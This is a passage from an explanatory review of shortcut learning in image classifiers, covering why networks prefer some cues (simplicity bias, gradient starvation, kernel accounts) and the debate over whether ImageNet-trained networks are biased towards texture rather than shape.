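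In a more realistic test, networks classified birds as land or water birds in images that combined photographs of birds with photographs of land or water. The bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, the networks' accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than the best classifier's would. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background was more available than the bird.

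That argument alone would be circular, because it infers a cue's availability from the network's reliance on it, which availability is supposed to explain. The researchers therefore also changed the pictures directly. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey made networks classify birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately, even when the background was equally predictive. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. Similar effects appeared in a network pretrained on ImageNet, with only its output layer trained on the birds.

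### Changing the match probability step by step

Park and colleagues varied the reliability of a cue in more detail. In one experiment, they drew handwritten digits with textured strokes and controlled how often the texture matched the digit. They trained frozen probes to name the digit from ten different representations of each picture: the raw pixels, the activity of two untrained networks, and the activity of seven pretrained ones. These are the averages over all ten representations and five seeds:

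| Match probability in training | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Texture-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 0.75 | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| 1, with degraded images | 87.3% | 3.8% | 79.6% |

As the texture became more reliable, the probes did better on matched pictures and worse on conflicting ones. Some of the fall in conflict accuracy is reasonable, because a classifier should follow the texture when the digit is hard to identify. At a match probability of 0.75, a texture appears with its own digit 75% of the time and with each of the nine others about 2.8% of the time, so its own digit is 27 times as likely as any particular other one. The matched accuracy of 91.2% shows that the probes combined the two cues, since the texture alone would give 75% and the digit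 alone about 62%. Park and colleagues do not subtract the reliance of the best classifier, as Hermann and colleagues do, so their figures show how much the probes used the texture but not how much of that use was excessive.

Conflict accuracy fell by 21 percentage points between match probabilities of 0.1 and 0.75, and by 38 points between 0.75 and 1, although the texture becomes more informative by about the same amount in each step. At a match probability of 1, following the texture gives the right answer on every training example. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports an even sharper drop for networks trained on small photographs with a planted shortcut. Accuracy on pictures without the shortcut was 78.2% when the shortcut's correlation with the label was 0.5, 74.8% at 0.8, 58.5% at 0.95 and 10.2% at 1, which is about chance for ten classes. A few counterexamples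 in the training data can therefore make a large difference to accuracy when the shortcut is missing or misleading.

The strength of the shortcut also affects how well methods for reducing reliance on it appear to work. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested several such methods. On altered pictures of digits, they did not substantially improve on ordinary training when the shortcut indicated the correct class in up to 85% of the examples that contained it. At 95%, most methods improved the score on reversed test data by about 5 to 10 points. The pattern was less regular on chest X-rays. Someone who tested these methods only with a moderately reliable shortcut might wrongly conclude that they do not work.

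### Degraded images and fainter textures

The last row of the digit table is a control. Unreliable textures might help only because they make training harder, in which case poor-quality images should help too. Park and colleagues tested this by degrading the training images while keeping the texture matched to the digit every time. Conflict accuracy was only 3.8%, so poor image quality alone did little to prevent the shortcut.

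They repeated the experiment with frozen probes on photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and also varied the strength of the added texture. A strength of 0.5 makes the texture much more prominent than a strength of 0.15. This table shows conflict accuracy:

| Texture strength | Match probability 0.1 | Match probability 0.75 | Match probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
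| 0.15 | 70.4% | 62.1% | 28.2% |
| 0.25 | 62.2% | 51.7% | 15.8% |
| 0.35 | 56.9% | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| 0.50 | 52.0% | 38.3% | 7.8% |

Both the reliability and the strength of the texture mattered. A stronger texture lowered accuracy even in the first column, where it carried no information about the label, so part of its effect must come from obscuring the object. It also made the probes follow the texture more often. At a match probability of 1, the texture-choice rate rose from 60.3% at the lowest strength to 90.3% at the highest.

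Conflict accuracy was 5.6% for degraded photographs and 11.4% for clear ones, with the same perfectly reliable texture in both cases. The degradation may have hidden the objects more than the textures, making the textures relatively more available.

### Does early training on an unreliable cue protect a network?

A probe learns only the last step of a task, so Park and colleagues also trained two whole networks from scratch on the photographs. As mentioned earlier, these networks followed the texture in about three quarters of conflicting pictures at a match probability of 0.75. The probes did so in only 29.3%, probably for two reasons. Most of the probes used networks that had already learned to recognise objects from other data, which made the objects more available. The probes were also linear classifiers, which showed little bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

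The researchers then tested whether early training with unreliable textures has a lasting benefit. After training at one of several match probabilities, each network continued on data in which the texture was highly predictive. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and these are the conflict accuracies before and after the change:

| Match probability in early training | Before the change | After one epoch | After 48 epochs |
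|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |

One epoch removed most of the benefit of starting with uninformative textures, raising those networks' texture-choice rate from 6.8% to 82.7%. After 48 epochs, all the networks followed the texture every time. Park and colleagues conclude that researchers need to keep the shortcut unreliable throughout training, including when they later adapt a network to a new task.

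The benefit lasted longer in a similar experiment with digits. A small convolutional network first trained at a match probability of 0.25 still had a conflict accuracy of 63.3% after one epoch on data with a highly predictive texture. The networks trained on photographs with the same initial match probability scored 1.7%. Digits are much easier to recognise, so the digit network may have had few errors left for the texture to correct, whereas the photograph networks still misclassified most objects. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to make the texture reliable only after the photograph networks have learned to recognise objects well.

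## Why do networks prefer some cues to others?

Training shifts a network's weights in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, so a cue that is large, simple or present in most examples tends to be learned first. Once the network gets most examples right using that cue, little error remains to drive the learning of other cues. Researchers have several accounts of this process, which agree on many cases but differ on whether more data, longer training or another loss function would change the outcome.

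### Two cues in a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier has two inputs. Cue A is +3 or −3, and its sign agrees with the label in 90% of the examples. Cue B is +1 or −1 and always agrees with the label. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the classifier answers with the sign of the score

*s* = *w*_A *x*_A + *w*_B *x*_B

Each cue's contribution to the score is its weight times its size. The classifier learns by reducing the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign.

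Both weights start at zero. In the first small step, each weight grows in proportion to the average of its cue times the label, which is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 for A and 1 for B. The cues' contributions to the output are therefore proportional to 2.4 × 3 = 7.2 for A and 1 × 1 = 1 for B, so the classifier follows A whenever the two conflict, even though B is never wrong. A's larger size increases its contribution twice, first by making its weight grow faster and then by multiplying that weight.

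Longer training changes this. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can get every training example right, training moves its weights toward the maximum-margin solution. This solution keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. Here, any weight on A would push the conflict examples closer to the boundary, so the maximum-margin solution uses B alone.

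If A also agreed with the label every time, the maximum-margin weights would be 3 to 1 and the contributions 9 to 1 in favour of A. Longer training would never correct this, because A would be right on every training example.

Even with conflict examples, the correction is slow. Soudry and colleagues showed that the weights approach their final direction only logarithmically, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly enlarging the weights while slowly rotating their direction. In this example, with a step size of 0.1, the classifier follows A in conflicts for roughly the first 100 steps, and B's contribution reaches ten times A's only after about a million steps. A conflict test can therefore give opposite results for the same classifier at different points in training.

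### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. The simple cue was positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary needed only one piece. For the complex cues, the two classes alternated in five bands along a line, so the boundary needed four pieces.

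Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on inputs with one simple cue and 49 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex cues at once had no effect on their answers. The networks still relied on the simple cue when there were 249 complex ones. Yet when the simple cue was removed, the networks learned the complex cues from the same number of examples and scored 100%.

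They also made pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result. Taking the top-ranked components of such networks as the most important, it found that the networks did attend to the photographs.

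Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer has this bias when the complex cue has three bands, with a value of 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. Early in training, every example pushes the simple cue's weight in the same direction, while the pushes on the complex cue's weight cancel out. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to any number of complex cues, as long as a straight boundary can separate the classes.

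The bias persisted when the simple cue was less reliable. In one experiment, the simple cue could give the right answer only 95% of the time, while every complex cue was perfect. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. The linear classifier above cannot memorise individual examples, so it has to use B to get the conflict examples right. A large network can memorise them without using the more reliable cue.

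### Gradient starvation

A second explanation is that if one cue is enough for the network to score its training examples correctly by a wide margin, it then learns little from them about the other cues. With the logistic loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(*ys*)), where *y* is the label (+1 or −1) and *s* is the network's score. This factor falls by more than 96%, from 0.5 when the score is zero to 0.018 when the score favours the right label by 4.

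*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and warned that networks would fail to learn informative but rare cues. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) then proved a version of it in *Gradient Starvation*. They showed that when a simplified network learns from two overlapping cues, the stronger one cue is, the less the trained network responds to the other.

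In the simplest experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, each class was a crescent of points. When the crescents interlocked slightly, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, another optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

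This is good evidence that one sufficient cue can stop a network from learning another, but simplicity bias also predicts it. A more specific test is to prevent the scores from growing so large. Pezeshki and colleagues did this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the square of the score, a method they call spectral decoupling.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits. Colour agreed with the label in about 85% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. Both networks had learned to use colour, but the second network's predictions from colour were much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. However, they chose the settings using the test data. The labels were also partly random, so shape predicted them only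 75% of the time in training, less often than colour did, and a preference for colour was reasonable.

Photographs of faces are a better test, because the task was to recognise hair colour and gender was the shortcut. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on blond men from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

### Coarse shading and fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies are broad patterns, such as shading from one side to the other, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as thin stripes. Earlier research found that networks trained to predict continuous values learn low frequencies first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested whether image classifiers do the same.

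One experiment used four sets of artificial pictures, each with four classes. In each set, one class contained frequencies from only a single band, which was the lowest band in the first set and the highest in the last. A standard image network learned this class first in all four sets, so the order of learning depended on how distinctive the frequencies were rather than how low they were.

In a set of photographs from ten categories, zebras have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and a network trained on the set learned to recognise them early. Wang and colleagues then kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for recognising zebras. The network still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other pictures as zebras, up from 0.2% with the complete pictures. A larger network relied less on this shortcut but learned another for airliners.

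Another of their tests is less convincing. They count it as a failure that networks trained on zebras seldom applied the label "zebra" to drawings and sculptures of horses, which have the same shape without the stripes. But a network that recognised zebras properly should not label a horse as a zebra either.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that networks preferred low frequencies in pictures where fine texture matters, such as fabrics and tissue samples. They removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test pictures, then trained new networks. Accuracy on colon tissue rose from 84% to 88%, so the original networks had been relying on broad shading even though finer detail predicted the answer better. But accuracy fell by about one percentage point on pictures of galaxies and satellite images.

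The two results are compatible if a cue's size matters as well as its distinctiveness. Low frequencies carry most of the energy in an image, so they resemble cue A. After removing them, Şirin and colleagues also rescaled each set of pictures to a standard spread of pixel values, which would have made the remaining detail larger. They did not test how much of the improvement came from the rescaling.

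### The kernel account

The neural tangent kernel measures, for each pair of inputs, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. For the linear classifier above, it is the product of the two A values plus the product of the two B values. An ordinary example (3, 1) and a conflict example (3, −1) have a kernel value of 9 − 1 = 8, while the ordinary example paired with itself has 9 + 1 = 10. A step on the ordinary example that raises its score therefore raises the conflict example's score by 80% as much, although the conflict example has the opposite label.

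From all these values, one can calculate the kernel's eigenfunctions. These are patterns of outputs across the data that the network learns independently of one another, each at its own speed. With squared error as the loss, the error that remains in a pattern after time *t* is proportional to

e^(−ηλ*t*)

where η is the step size and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The linear example has two patterns, with eigenvalues of about 9.7 and 0.34. The first mostly follows cue A, and the classifier learns it about 29 times as fast as the other.

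Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analysed a linear network trained on clusters of examples, such as water birds on water and water birds on land. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, and they can also keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight for a cluster is

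*w* = π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² measures how widely the examples scatter around their centres. For clusters with 45% and 5% of the data, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83 when σ² = 0.01, but 0.47 and 0.09 when σ² = 0.5. Cluster size thus hardly matters when the examples in each cluster are nearly identical, and matters a lot when they vary.

Lim and colleagues then measured how closely different labellings matched the top eigenfunctions in a pretrained image network. On photographs of birds and of faces, the shortcut labels matched better than the true ones. But they had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this was not an independent test. Their result on pictures of digits is more informative. Enlarging a telltale patch from one pixel to 49 increased the match between the patch and the top eigenfunctions.

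The theory assumes an extremely wide network, in which the kernel stays fixed during training. A large eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee lasting influence, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. In the linear example, A dominates the top eigenfunction, but a fully trained classifier uses B.

### Where in the network do shortcuts reside?

Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks and found that no single group of layers accounts for a shortcut. They also measured how much of the damage depends on the last layer.

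When a digit in the corner of the training pictures revealed the label, one standard network's error on clean pictures rose from 4.3% to 25.3%. Keeping the earlier blocks trained with the shortcut and retraining only the last layer on clean pictures would have reduced the error to about 9%. Across four network designs and three datasets, retraining the last layer this way recovered between 67% and 88% of the lost accuracy. The earlier blocks still contained most of the information about the intended cue, but the last layer used it poorly.

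These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they had probably learned useful cues before they encountered the shortcut. The result therefore doesn't rule out gradient starvation in networks trained from scratch, which may never learn the intended cue.

Which blocks made a shortcut easier to use depended on the shortcut. In a small vision transformer, the first three blocks accounted for 81% of this effect when the shortcut was a digit in the corner, but only 16% when it was a person's gender. For gender, a more abstract cue, the fifth block contributed most.

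### Where the accounts disagree

In the linear example, both cues need only one cut, so Shah and colleagues' measure of simplicity does not explain a preference for A. Gradient starvation and the kernel account both predict that the network will at first rely more on the larger cue. Hermann and colleagues' experiments on availability support them, because enlarging a cue made networks rely on it more. Scimeca and colleagues' explanation is that more of the possible weight settings solve the task using some cues than others. This is harder to test separately, since an easy cue may also have more solutions.

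The accounts also differ on the loss function. If the main problem is that the logistic loss rewards ever larger scores, spectral decoupling should solve it. Lim and colleagues proved that in a linear network, a very strong penalty of this kind leads to the same boundary as squared error, which can still favour the shortcut, and they confirmed this in a small nonlinear network trained on four clusters of points. The linear example shows the limits of such penalties more simply. If A and B always agree, every input is (3, 1) or (−3, −1), so training that starts with both weights at zero keeps them in a 3 to 1 ratio, whatever the loss function.

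Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make a prediction about the amount of data. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

*L* + *N* × *d*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples and *d* is the average number of bits needed to correct the rule's prediction for each one. Suppose that a colour rule has *L* = 100 and *d* = 0.5, and a shape rule has *L* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.1. Colour is cheaper up to 2,250 examples, and shape is cheaper beyond that.

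To test this, they trained networks on digits with informative colours or watermarks and recorded the training set size at which the networks switched cues. The predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. More data was not always better, because with enough examples the networks moved from the digit's shape to a large set of watermarks, which were harder to learn but predicted the training labels more accurately. The method needs a list of the cues in advance, and it estimates *L* by training networks on each cue alone. It also implies that Shah and colleagues' networks would eventually switch to the perfect complex cues with a large enough training set, which would be worth testing.

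Researchers agree less about training time. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) report in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and only later came to rely mainly on the digit. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the shortcut, while smaller batches, which make the weight updates more erratic, weakened it. Their theory predicts the effect of batch size but assumes the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the intended cue.

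Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for a different kind of data. They proved that the bias towards simple cues grows stronger late in training, and suggested that what a network has learned by the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions. One possible reason for the disagreement is that, in the linear example, longer training helps only if the data include conflict examples. A direct test would train the same network with and without such examples and repeat the conflict test at regular intervals.

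## Are image classifiers biased towards texture?

When an image combines one object's outline with another's surface texture, networks with standard ImageNet training usually name the object that matches the texture, while people name the one that matches the outline. Later experiments confirmed this but attributed it mostly to training rather than architecture. They also found that breaking up small pieces of outline reduces the same networks' accuracy much more than smoothing away fine surface detail. Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to distinguish shape from texture.

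### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Before 2018, the evidence was mixed. Ritter and colleagues had found that an ImageNet network matched objects by shape more than by colour. But other researchers had found that ImageNet networks could still classify pictures whose overall shape was destroyed, and did badly on sketches, which have outlines but no texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on images in which shape and texture conflicted.

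The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, such as a patch of skin or fur for an animal, or many bottles side by side for the bottle category. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly.

They then combined the pictures by style transfer. This method adjusts an image until the layout of its activity inside a trained network matches that of the object photograph, and the correlations between the network's filters, averaged over all positions, match those of the texture picture. Averaging discards most information about where things are, so the result might have the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in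 all, and left out the 80 in which both cues came from the same category.

Ten people saw each of these cue-conflict images for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers mapped the networks' answers from ImageNet's 1,000 categories to the same 16. They measured shape bias as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither cue do not count. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet), with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

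Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks could classify ImageNet images without using shape. A network called BagNet, restricted here to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. They therefore repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. After training on these pictures, BagNet scored only 10%, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79%.

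A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture had not changed, so the researchers concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Feinman and Lake also used training data to teach small networks a shape bias. Training on the repainted pictures alone lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of picture together recovered most of the loss.

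### Training choices that change the bias

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture and use it only when they have to. It trained networks from scratch to name either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflicted. The fairest comparison used large letters built from small copies of another letter, so that both tasks involved the same 26 letters at different sizes. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data to learn the large letter.

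Researchers therefore examined how networks are trained on ImageNet, usually with random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of it. A crop of an elephant's side shows plenty of skin but no outline, so random cropping makes shape a less reliable cue. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on centre crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

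They also altered the training photographs in ways that disturb surfaces more than outlines. This table shows how the effects added up for ResNet-50, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
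| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Random noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

A network could be made to follow shape more often than texture without using repainted pictures. The first three alterations hardly affected accuracy, but the later ones lowered it.

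The task and the architecture mattered less. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to recognise altered copies of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage. Replacing convolution with attention, the main operation in transformers, left the bias almost unchanged (20.2% against 23.2%). A network designed to resemble the visual system of primates scored 20.3%.

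Hermann and colleagues also trained probes to classify shape and texture from the activations of frozen, ImageNet-trained networks. On images whose shape and texture conflicted, a probe on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. In ResNet-50 the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Both networks therefore encoded a lot of information about shape, although they seldom classified images by it. Much of this information was lost in the final layers, where Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that networks made poor use of the intended cue.

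### What the ratio leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that shape bias, because it is a ratio, cannot show how well a network uses either shape or texture. In their example, one network predicts the shape's class for 8% of the images and the texture's class for 2%, while another predicts them for 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often.

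A network's shape bias can rise mainly because it gives fewer texture answers, as happened in an experiment by Hermann and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 to judge how far pictures had been rotated, then trained its final layer to recognise objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels throughout. It named the shape in 14.2% of the images, compared with 13.5% for the other network, and the texture in 29.8%, compared with 48.2%. In the table above, by contrast, shape answers more than tripled, so those alterations did make the network better at naming shapes.

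Limiting the possible answers also changes the result. If a network's first guess for an image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that allows only cats and dogs records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that when all 1,000 categories were allowed, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the labels raised these averages to 20% and 30%. The ratio often changes less. It rose from 17.8% to 22.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but fell from 90% to 74% for one network trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it.

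*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses the original images. It compares ordinary classifiers with generative models, which learn what the images themselves look like, and reports that generative models lean more towards shape. One purely generative model gave erratic results because its classification layer still had its random starting weights. A shape bias can be calculated even for a classifier that has learned nothing, so researchers need to report the shape and texture answers separately.

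### Were the pictures a fair test?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues identify three faults in the original experiment. First, transferring a texture also transfers other cues, including colour and pieces of outline. For example, when the researchers gave a boat the texture of chairs, recognisable parts of chairs appeared in the picture.

Their second objection is that style transfer fills the background as well as the object, so the texture covers much more of the picture than the shape does. Networks combine evidence from all positions, and the experiments with coloured circles and squares showed that enlarging a cue can be enough to make a network rely on it. A control by Geirhos and colleagues supports this objection. They filled the outline of one object with the texture of another and left the background white. People still mostly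 classified these pictures by shape, but the networks' bias towards texture was weaker than with style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues considered these pictures harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less clearly.

The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. The icons are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because people apparently had trouble seeing the textures at all. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore shape and click on the texture. Hermann and colleagues calculated from the published data that these people were right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

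Kim and colleagues measured how far people agree about the cues. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*_e) / (1 − *P*_e)

*P* is the share of pairs of raters who give the same answer, and *P*_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the original images, kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. With 16 equally common answers, a kappa of 0.29 means two people name the same texture about a third of the time.

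The human score of 95.9% therefore partly reflects textures that people could hardly recognise. Participants had recognised nearly all of the texture pictures before style transfer, so the difficulty came from combining them with the objects. The textures may have been easier for networks to recognise, because style transfer copies texture by matching activity inside a network trained on ImageNet. Hermann and colleagues point out that the images are therefore not independent of the networks under test.

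### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues tested reliance on cues rather than preference between them. They took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one cue in each version. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up smaller parts of the object, which they call local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of category names, not icons.

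The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
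| Vision Transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the small parts were out of place. A modern training recipe, with many more passes through the data and stronger image augmentation, raised the 28% to 62% in the same architecture. Modern training does not always have this effect, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24%. The transformer trained with captions came closest to people.

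The researchers removed much more local shape than texture, so their results don't show that local shape matters several times as much. By their measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the original shape, while the smoothing filter left about half of the original texture. A stronger filter would have made the test more equal, but it would also have blurred the outlines.

Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these lines by drawing them over intact pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% after shuffling, so the lines account for up to half of the loss in this case.

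Other choices affected the comparison with people. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above one half, a condition the human test did not have. When they used each network's most probable answer instead, the basic ResNet-50's score on the 6 × 6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%. The score of ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people. The researchers had also chosen most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so they may be unusually easy for such a network.

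Texture mattered more when the network had to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet categories, many of which have similar shapes. Average accuracy on this task fell to 62% of the original when texture was reduced and to 24% when local shape was disrupted. The network still depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the categories.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them and can add artefacts. They also warn that some alterations used in training resemble their test. One common method blanks out squares in the training pictures, so a network may handle shuffled pieces better because it was trained on disrupted pictures. This could explain part of the benefit of modern training. Their study of people used brief exposures and few categories, so it may miss much of what people do with ordinary vision.

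### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

A suppression test works on any collection of pictures, whereas style transfer needs objects with recognisable outlines. Burgert and colleagues therefore repeated their test with a ResNet-50 on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and views of the ground from above. To compare collections with different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and the original accuracy gives 1:

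relative accuracy = (*A*_suppressed − *A*_chance) / (*A*_original − *A*_chance)

If a network correctly classifies 90% of images from ten equally common categories, and 50% after a cue is removed, its relative accuracy is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5.

On everyday photographs, networks depended most on local shape. Results on medical images varied more, but removing colour usually hurt performance a lot, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin, where colour helps with diagnosis. Chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour to remove. On aerial views, networks depended more on texture and colour than on shape, probably because repeating patterns identify fields and housing estates.

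These networks had the same architecture, so the differences must come mainly from the pictures and the task. Pretraining on ImageNet also made the aerial classifiers rely slightly more on shape and less on texture and colour. A preference for texture is a shortcut only where texture is not the intended cue, and texture may well be an intended cue for recognising farmland.

### Testing each cue alone

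Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate images. They selected ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. The shape images are white outlines on black. They made the texture images by cutting patches from inside the object and rearranging them. Agreement scores between raters were 0.98 for the new shapes and 0.80 for the new textures, both well above those for the original images.

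They score a network by how high the right category comes in its ranking of all the ImageNet categories. If the right category has rank *r*_i for image *i*, the network's sensitivity to the cue over *N* images is

S = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*_i

An image contributes 1 if the right category comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. These are the results for four versions of ResNet-50, alongside their shape bias on the original images:

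| Training | Shape bias, old test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary and repainted pictures | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Resistance to small designed changes | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The ordinary network was about equally sensitive to shape and texture. The modern recipe made it much better at recognising shape, but the old ratio did not reflect this because the network also became more sensitive to texture. The network in the last row had by far the highest shape bias on the old test, but it was worse than the ordinary network at recognising either shape or texture alone.

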